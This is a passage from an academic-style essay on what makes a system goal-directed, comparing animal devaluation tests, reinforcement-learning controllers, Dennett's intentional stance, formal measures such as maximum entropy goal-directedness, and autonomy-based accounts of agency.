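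Changing the link between action and reward has not revealed habits either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people to press keys that earned coins 60 per cent of the time, while waiting earned nothing. They then changed the task so that waiting earned coins 90 per cent of the time. In the first of three experiments, 50 people had practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. After the change, the rate of both responses fell from about 0.9 per second to just under 0.4.

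Time pressure seems to affect whether people act out of habit. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more training favoured the well-practised set more when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this bias largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. Practice may create habits that people override as soon as they have time to think, so an experiment without a time limit would miss them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also points to the short training in most laboratory studies, since everyday habits take weeks or months to form.

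### Predicted outcomes and stored values

Reinforcement learning has a distinction much like the one between goal-directed actions and habits. A model-based controller uses a model of what each action leads to. In the simplest case it works out the value of an action *a* when it has to choose, as

*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action produces that outcome, and *U*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth now. Dickinson's instrumental criterion corresponds to the first factor and his goal criterion to the second. A model-free controller stores only the value *Q*(*a*) that it has learned from past rewards, with no record of which outcome the value came from.

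In the two-lever example that illustrated Butlin's criterion, the left lever was worth 1. The right lever led to a room with food worth 5, so it was worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A rat with either kind of controller learns to press the right lever. Now suppose the room contains a second kind of food. The rat eats some of this second food in its home cage and an experimenter then makes it ill, so that the second food is worth 0.

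A model-based rat predicts that the right lever leads to the room and that the room contains the second food. It calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0, compares this with 1, and presses the left lever on the very next trial. A model-free rat still has 4.5 stored for the right lever and 1 for the left, so it presses the right one. Suppose that each visit moves its stored values halfway towards what it has just experienced:

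| Visit to the room | Stored value of the room afterwards | Stored value of the right lever afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The first visit does not affect the lever's value, because the rat updates that value when it enters the room, before it reaches the food. The right lever's value falls below 1 only after five visits, and the rat then switches to the left lever.

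The stored values would fall in the same way if the rat had never been ill and the experimenter had only removed the food. A gradual decline in pressing during a test without food is therefore not evidence of goal-directedness. Adams and Dickinson's evidence was the difference in pressing between two groups of rats, neither of which received food for it.

Changing the link between action and reward distinguishes the two controllers less clearly. If the experimenter swapped the levers, both rats would need new experience to detect the change, and both would eventually adapt. A model-free learner can therefore pass a test of the instrumental criterion that checks only whether the animal eventually stops an action that no longer produces the reward. The devaluation test is more informative because an animal that knows what its action produces already has everything it needs to change its behaviour.

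The model-free rat fully satisfies Butlin's criterion, but nothing in it represents the food when it presses the lever. DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, also satisfies the criterion without representing the outcome, since it chooses moves using stored estimates of their value. If its programmers decided that points no longer mattered, it would keep collecting them until further training changed those estimates.

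A system can also pass the devaluation test without learning by trial and error. If a programmer reversed the handwritten scores in a chess program that never learns, so that losing scored highest, its next move would change. The program would not adjust to a change in the rules of chess, so it fails the instrumental criterion as Dickinson understands it. Acting on a represented outcome should therefore not be ranked above trial-and-error selection on a single scale, even though the rat learns by trial and error and then acts on what it expects.

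### Whether the criteria demand too much

Okasha agrees with several earlier critics that the instrumental criterion is too demanding. An animal needs to learn causal relations in order to reason that doing one thing would bring about another. But it can act on belief-like and desire-like states without such reasoning, and it might have these states without being able to learn a new causal relation. Okasha would count behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without such states, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer.

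In 1995, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to how Heyes and Dickinson interpreted omission experiments. They suggested that an animal that keeps approaching food, even when approaching is meant to cancel the food, may simply believe wrongly that approaching works. Some chicks in one such experiment still got food about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps often enough to sustain that belief.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food, and then lost the food whenever it pecked. The signal soon stopped predicting food, so the bird stopped pecking, but then food followed the signal again and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the bird had kept pecking because it mistakenly believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have made it peck less, but instead this made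 it start pecking again.

This answers the suggestion about mistaken beliefs, but it shows only that the pecking does not depend on what the bird knows about its effects. The pigeon may still want the food and be unable to hold back. Heyes and Dickinson reply more generally that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires has to say what would count against the explanation. Otherwise the explanation will also cover sunflowers turning towards the sun. Natural selection makes unthinking behaviour look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings, so they think the only way to tell it apart from behaviour based on beliefs and desires is to change what the behaviour leads to.

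The thermostat provides another reason to keep some form of the instrumental criterion. If someone turns its dial down from 20 °C to 12 °C, the heater stops at once, without any new experience of a warm hall. The thermostat therefore meets the goal criterion as well as Adams and Dickinson's rats do. It fails the instrumental criterion because it cannot learn whether running the heater warms the hall, and would keep running it if the wiring were reversed.

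The tests are also hard to apply outside the laboratory. When a predator comes near its young, a piping plover feigns a broken wing and leads it away, adjusting the display to the predator's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau, who studied this behaviour, concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. To run a devaluation test, an experimenter would have to make the chicks' safety worthless to their parent and see whether the display stopped. Until someone finds a way to do that, we can't use Dickinson's criteria to decide whether the display is goal-directed.

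## Goal-directedness as what best predicts the behaviour

Someone who assumes that a plover wants to lead predators away from its chicks can predict much of what it will do, even though no experimenter can make the chicks worthless to it. If a fox turns back towards the nest, for example, the bird should try again to attract the fox's attention. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having one.

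### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long, so people mostly use this stance to predict breakdowns. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program. As Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers*, almost anyone can use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

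Someone taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has, and predicts that the computer will make it. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in any other way. Unlike the design stance, the intentional stance assumes that the program plays well, so its predictions fail when the program plays badly. A loose wire can make predictions from either stance fail. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person may use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

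The strategy works on animals too. A mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese, and we can predict this without knowing anything about its brain or training. We assume that the mouse believes what it can see and wants what a mouse needs. Without these assumptions, almost any action would fit some combination of belief and desire. A mouse that ran to the cat, for example, might have mistaken it for cheese. Dennett justifies these assumptions by appealing to natural selection, which tends to eliminate animals with unsuitable desires or badly mistaken beliefs.

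### The lectern and the thermostat

This strategy could give everything a goal. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. If the lectern is rational, this correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

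A thermostat is harder to dismiss, but it is too generous to credit it with even about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. It has no concept of a room or a boiler. The same control mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating, which gives people more reason to say that its internal states are about the temperature of that particular room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which it first acquires a real representation of the world, and he treats the differences between a thermostat and a person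 as enormous differences of degree.

Dennett starts with the intentional stance's success in predicting a system's behaviour, and regards an inner state as a representation only because of its role in that behaviour. Okasha's proposal explains in the opposite order, starting with an inner state that represents the goal.

### Whether the patterns are real

Engineers understand thermostats well enough to predict them without mentioning beliefs or desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that superintelligent Martians might be able to predict people in the same way, by calculating the movements of their particles. If having a goal depends on the usefulness of the intentional stance, people would seem to have goals only for observers who can't make these calculations.

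Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The Martians would miss the pattern if they did not see what these alternatives have in common. Observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

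Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, a short rule describes the whole picture. If nine dots break the rule, listing them as exceptions adds about ten bits each, which still leaves the total far below 900. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

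Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. One may use a simple rule and tolerate many errors, while the other uses a complicated rule and makes few. Both could make money by betting on the next data point, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one is right. He accepts the same conclusion for beliefs and desires. Two accounts of what someone wants may predict that person's behaviour about equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

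His most striking example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a pattern of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. Nothing in this world is hidden or random, so the physical stance predicts it perfectly, but only by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognizes that the pattern is playing chess can often predict its next move in their head, though they may be wrong if the program plays badly. The intentional stance can't be more accurate than the physical stance here, so its advantage is that it requires far less calculation.

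### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. A device model states directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent model gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best available action towards it. The method combines many models of each kind into a weighted mixture. If *A* is the probability that the agent mixture gives to the observed behaviour, *D* is the probability that the device mixture gives to it, and the two were equally likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives

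*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. The device models could react only to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of model allowed for some random moves.

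| Behaviour | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds measure the strength of the evidence, not how well the system pursues its goal. The wasteful route to a balloon gives much higher odds than the direct one because it is longer and harder to explain by simple reactions. In the random case, giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have predicted the moves better than either mixture did. A system can therefore count as a device even if no one has a good account of its mechanism.

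The verdict also depends on which goals the observer allows. One path headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. The device mixture predicted this path better than agents with a single fixed goal did, but agents that could change their goal predicted it far better still. One might also say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four allowed.

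Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards one of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo, although the network only reacts to the position on the board. A full mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

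Even this comparison depends on how one measures the complexity of a description. Any agent model can be turned into a device model by adding a general program that works out the best action for a given goal. That program has a fixed length, so if only length matters, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most that amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, but then agent descriptions may need a penalty, because the computation used for planning is not counted. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, since it depends on the observer's prior knowledge and computing power.

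### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions bring about. They argue that someone who looks only at what a system actually does can mistake an accident for an agent. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They add that a single choice between two options can already be described so briefly that describing it by a goal cannot be any shorter.

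Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, which reverses the two figures. If the mouse learns of the change and starts choosing left, it passes the test.

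The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example because it lasts over many trials. Kenton and colleagues call such a change an intervention on a mechanism. Secretly moving the cheese on one trial would be an object-level intervention, which even a perfect agent could not adapt to.

A further intervention can show which goal the mouse is pursuing. Suppose it also changes its choice when the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time. The experimenter then makes the chance of cheese the same in both squares and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such tests correctly identifies every decision and the goal it serves, provided agents always respond optimally and experimenters can intervene on every variable.

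The test resembles Dickinson's instrumental criterion. A thermostat fails both because it would still switch on in cold weather if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. A network that has stopped learning generally fails the test too, although the training process that produced it passes. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

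### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the same causal model can contain an agent or not depending on whether someone has labelled some of its variables as mechanisms. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), returns to Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness and gives a score.

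1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies cover every level of competence and assume nothing else about the system.
3. Find the model policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every option the same probability.

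The accuracy of a prediction here is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice that the system made. For a system with policy *π*, the score is

MEG(*π*) = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions, *d* is the option the system takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over the situations and choices that *π* produces, and the maximum is over the model policies *m*.

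### A mouse with two options

Suppose that a mouse chooses once between two options, only one of which has cheese, and that *U* is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise. For a single choice, the model policies take option *a* with probability

*m*(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all options *b*. The number *β* represents how strongly utility guides the choice. At zero the policy chooses at random, at large positive values it almost always takes the cheese, and at large negative values it almost always avoids it. Between them the model policies cover every probability of taking the cheese, so the best predictor of a mouse that takes it with probability *p* is the model policy that does the same. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

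MEG = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

For *p* = 0.9 the last two terms are about −0.14 and −0.33, which leaves 0.53. For the same mouse, a model policy that took the cheese 99 per cent of the time would be overconfident and give only 0.32. A mouse that takes the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always takes it scores 1.

The formula gives the same result if one swaps *p* and 1 − *p*, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues adopt this convention for simplicity, and because it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They note that one could instead make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance:

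| Probability of taking the cheese | Score in the paper's convention | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper uses natural logarithms, so its scores are about 0.69 times those in bits. The mouse in its example takes the cheese with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits.

### When the utility function is unknown

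An observer often has no particular goal in mind, in which case MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The observer can also just name some target variables and allow every utility function that depends on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three kinds of utility function matter: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. For the mouse with *p* = 0.9, the first two score 0.53 bits and the third scores 0, so MEG is still 0.53 bits.

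The score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target includes the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. We would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the target leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, since the system may still be goal-directed.

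### What the mathematics guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure.

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. Rewarding the mouse with 100 points instead of 1 does not make it more goal-directed.
- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log *n* over the decisions. Random choice scores 0. A policy scores the maximum if it is the only best one or the only worst one.
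- A system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions cannot affect.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so ten two-way choices can yield up to 10 bits. A higher score may therefore mean only that the system had more decisions to make or more options to choose from.

A further theorem shows that if a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. The proof assigns each possible state tomorrow the average utility of the weeks that could follow it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both utility functions, so any model policy available for next week is also available for tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the outcome is known, but cannot tell from the score whether tomorrow's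 state is the goal or only a means to a later one. Distinguishing these possibilities requires something like Kenton and colleagues' test, which breaks the link between the means and the goal.

### What the score grades

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As expected, the score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then made the task easier by increasing the number of goal squares, and calculated the score of the best policy for each version:

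| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the number of goal squares increased, although it rose slightly at the last step. The score from the search over utility functions stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well. With one goal square, this score should have been at least as high as the score for the actual reward, but the search does not always find the best utility function.

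MEG therefore accounts for how few of the available policies achieve the goal, but not for how hard it is to work out what to do. A chess player who spends an hour calculating which of two legal moves wins, and then plays it, scores 1 bit, the same as the mouse that takes visible cheese.

The score also doesn't depend on how the system produces its behaviour, so a program that plans each move and a table that lists the same moves get the same score. It doesn't measure what the system would do in other situations either. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early difference leads them into different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might solve this problem, but they leave that to future work.

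### When the mechanism predicts just as well

Suppose a marble rests in the middle of a short track, and someone tips the track left or right with equal probability. The marble always rolls to the lower end. If we treat its direction as a decision and assign a utility of 1 to reaching the lower end, the marble scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that always takes the cheese. Tomasik gives a similar example of a washer on a string, which falls back whenever someone lifts it, unless a table "thwarts" its efforts to reach the floor.

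Gravity also predicts every roll of the marble, so it too is 1 bit better than random guessing. The goal therefore predicts no better than the mechanism, but MEG does not show this because it compares the goal only with random choice. Orseau and colleagues' method compares goals with mechanisms. They observe that wanting to reach the ground would not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path.

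However, requiring a goal to predict behaviour more accurately than the mechanism does would be too strict. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can run it and predict every output exactly, so by that standard no such network could have a goal. A goal can improve on the mechanism only by giving a simpler or more general description. Jonathan Bennett proposes a condition of this kind in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation is likely to cover just those cases. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

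A thermostat does not meet Bennett's condition, because one simple rule, "switch on when the reading is below the setting", describes everything it does. The rule is about as short as the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, and it predicts equally well in ordinary conditions. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the rule correctly predicts that the thermostat will switch the cooler on in a cold room, while the goal predicts that it will leave the cooler off. Yet if the room is too warm as often as it is too cold, and utility depends on moving the temperature towards 20 °C, the thermostat's MEG score is 1 bit per decision both before and after the change. Only the signed version of MEG shows that the thermostat now drives the temperature the wrong way.

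## Whether the goal must be the system's own

A thermostat set to 20 °C works to bring the room to 20 °C. If someone turns the dial to 12 °C, it works just as steadily for 12 °C. The goal therefore seems to belong to whoever turned the dial, and the thermostat seems to have it only as a record of what that person wants.

Part of this objection is that the reference value came from outside, which is a weak complaint on its own. If a thermostat picked its setting each morning with a random number generator, nobody would have chosen today's 17 °C, but that would hardly make 17 °C more the thermostat's own goal. The more serious complaint is that a thermostat is no worse off in a cold room than in a warm one.

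### What counts as failure

The strongest case for requiring that success matter to the system starts from the fact that a system can fail to reach a goal, so anyone who says a system has a goal should be able to say what failure would be. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that if a goal were just the state in which a system tends to end up, no system could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

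A stored reference value gives a thermostat a target, but it can still be unclear what counts as missing that target. Suppose a candle under the thermometer keeps the reading up while the house freezes. The occupant would call this a failure, but nothing in the thermostat settles whether it has failed to heat the house or succeeded in controlling its reading. By contrast, a bacterium that swims away from its food starves whatever anyone thinks of its behaviour, so its survival provides a standard of failure that doesn't depend on an observer.

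In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an artefact counts as a single thing only because people treat it as one. Those people must already be individuals in their own right, or the explanation never ends. The same regress argument applies to goals. If a thermostat gets its goal from a building's occupant, she may have got hers from someone else, but the chain cannot go on for ever. Some systems must therefore have goals that nobody gave them, but it does not follow that a goal given by someone else is not a goal.

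### Bedau's argument from value

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau argues for a link between goals and benefits by trying to repair Nagel's way of excluding the marble in the bowl. If a goal-directed system needs at least two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on the bob while the local temperature changes the length of the band. If the system needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also qualifies. Bedau concludes that making a pendulum more complex never gives it a goal, and that what it lacks is value, because its return to rest need not do anyone any good.

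Bedau then imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movements now help the creature stay upright, and they are part of something goal-directed. He argues that the creature's complexity doesn't make the difference, because a complex solar system could contain a similar part without anything in it having a goal.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate value. Unlike the solar system, the creature can benefit, but it also pursues goals by any of the usual criteria. The marble may count as part of a goal-directed system simply because the creature was already one.

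Bedau's condition also allows the beneficiary to be something other than the system that pursues the goal. His examples include a steam engine's governor, which benefits the people who use the engine. In a note he loosens the condition further by accepting cases where someone only believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value, so a thermostat easily qualifies.

The stricter claim, that the goal must be good for the system pursuing it, needs an account of which things can benefit. Bedau says that a plant and the vortex in a draining bath both need water to persist, but that water is good only for the plant because only the plant has interests of its own. He leaves it to a theory of value to explain why.

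### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition of agency offers a possible explanation. They set three conditions.

The first is individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making the membrane that separates it from the water around it, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone uses them together. More exactly, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The parts of a thermostat don't meet this condition, because they would stay unchanged for years if taken apart and left in a drawer.

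The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues decline to define this by who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird, which the 1943 classification counted as passive, is acting even though the wind carries it. Nor can an observer read it off the movements alone. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it follow almost the same path through the air. The difference is that the diver brought about the conditions under which gravity took over. They express this with three equations:

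d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not, because for limited periods the system changes *p*, a subset of the conditions in *Q*. The diver's leg muscles do this at the edge of the cliff. A thermostat arguably does it too, since its switch determines whether the heater can warm the room.

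The third condition is a norm that comes from the system itself, so that its interventions can succeed or fail by its own standard. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person but does not answer to any such norm. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
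| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a living thing, the norm comes from the same network of processes that makes it an individual. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-sustaining organization that regulates its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain it. They do not require an agent to be alive, and they leave room for artificial ones. The network could also consist of habits or patterns of brain activity.

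### Beginning, adjusting and ending

In 2025 Barandiaran and Rama extended this approach from agents to individual pieces of behaviour. An animal's habits support one another much as the chemical reactions in a cell do, and in their view the most general goal of behaviour is to keep this web of habits going. Each more specific goal is a means to the one above it. Barandiaran and Rama list three requirements for what they call teleological behaviour.

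- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Adaptive execution.** The system must be able to compensate for disturbances and switch to another method if something blocks the first. This covers roughly what earlier writers called persistence and plasticity.
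- **Meaningful termination.** Success must lead on to some other activity. Failure must also have consequences, such as an adjustment, a different method or a switch to another goal that serves the same higher end. A faulty washing machine that repeats one programme endlessly does not meet this requirement.

They illustrate the requirements with a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the infant then has to wait a few seconds, it reaches for A.

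Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is still trying to get the toy. Infants adjust their reach if an experimenter moves the target, and after searching in the wrong place they look more at the people around them, which suggests they expected to find something. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a failure of coordination, in which memory of earlier movements draws the arm to A while short-term memory of where the toy went draws the eyes to B. The account fits an experiment in which infants moved to the opposite side of the table after the A trials. They kept reaching to the same side of their bodies, which was now B's side, and so found the toy.

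Some of the evidence is thin. Barandiaran and Rama found no study that put obstacles in the infants' way during this task, so they rely on research into how infants cope with slopes and stairs. They also found little published on what infants do immediately after a wrong search, and cite experimenters' personal reports that some infants then try B.

The larger difficulty is that this evidence shows how the search unfolds, not that the search is directed at the toy because it helps to sustain the infant's web of habits. A robot vacuum cleaner could begin a trip to its charger, steer around a chair, try a second route and eventually give up and signal for help. Barandiaran and Rama would exclude it because failure means nothing to the robot, but this repeats the original objection to the thermostat and adds no further finding about behaviour. They also allow that artefacts "may be said to be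 goal-directed", and deny only that artefacts are genuinely teleological.

### Norms, survival and anticipation

Other biologists and philosophers keep the idea that goal-directed activity can go wrong but require less of the system behind it. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) hold that such activity must meet standards of accuracy, timing and effectiveness. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury as such. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they are exposed to when there is an injury. Clots can start too late, or form where they should not and block an artery.

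Hill and colleagues distinguish being goal-directed from "having a goal", and claim only that clotting is goal-directed. In clotting, as with a thermostat, the part that does the work can differ from what benefits. A clot is good for the animal, and a thermostat's switching is good for the household. One can answer that a platelet belongs to the animal it serves, whereas a thermostat does not belong to a living body. But then the requirement that the goal be the system's own applies to the whole animal, and a thermostat might meet it as part of a larger system that includes the occupant, whose own control loop sets the dial.

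In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a stricter scheme, separating several conditions that other writers treat as one. A system is autonomous if it produces and maintains the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it also tends towards states that support its survival. It is an agent only if it adjusts how it interacts with its environment to take account of what has not yet happened, using an internal organization that it maintains itself. A cell that merely repaired damage to its membrane would be maintaining itself, but it would not be an agent in this sense.

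They propose an index of how far a system maintains its own means of control:

SCI = Σ *W*(*i*) *m*(*i*) *f*(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*)

The sum runs over the parts *i* that turn signals into effects. *W* is how much a part matters to the system's survival, *m* is 1 if the system itself maintains the part and 0 if not, and *f* is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts control and 0 if not. A robot that depends on a sensor and a motor controller, equally important and both made in a factory, scores 0. If it could rebuild the controller but not the sensor, it would score 0.5.

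The index makes self-maintenance testable in principle, since an experimenter can damage a part and see whether the system restores it. But it does not show that a system must maintain itself to have a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson assume this in their definition of goal-directedness, which excludes systems whose goals are assigned from outside.

### Goals that evolution set

Natural selection set the temperature the human body maintains, 37 °C, and the levels at which people feel thirsty or short of breath. If a thermostat's 20 °C target isn't its own because it came from outside, then the body's targets aren't its own either. Attributing those targets to higher control loops in the same body doesn't avoid the problem, because evolution shaped those loops as well.

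People take on goals from parents and employers, so a goal can be someone's own even if somebody else had it first. A thermostat's goal therefore can't be dismissed just because it came from a designer who wanted something, rather than from natural selection, which wants nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a social norm may originate outside a person, but they say the person internalizes it, acts on it, and is affected by succeeding or failing.

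The argument from evolution therefore refutes the requirement that a system be the source of its own goals, but not the requirement that it have a stake in meeting them. A person whose temperature falls far enough below 37 °C will die, whoever or whatever set that figure. Barandiaran and Rama explicitly base norms on how an organism works now, not on its evolutionary history.

### Ends that destroy the system

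A goal need not promote the survival of the system that pursues it. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and then die, and people go on hunger strike. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that self-sacrifice is a goal that does not extend the individual's life.

These cases are a weaker objection to Bedau's condition, because the action may benefit others, or the person may believe that it will. The 2009 definition can also accommodate some of them, because it requires only that an action help to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system. Lighting a cigarette maintains the smoker's habit, even though it harms the smoker's lungs. The drawback is that almost anything an animal does repeatedly will meet this definition.

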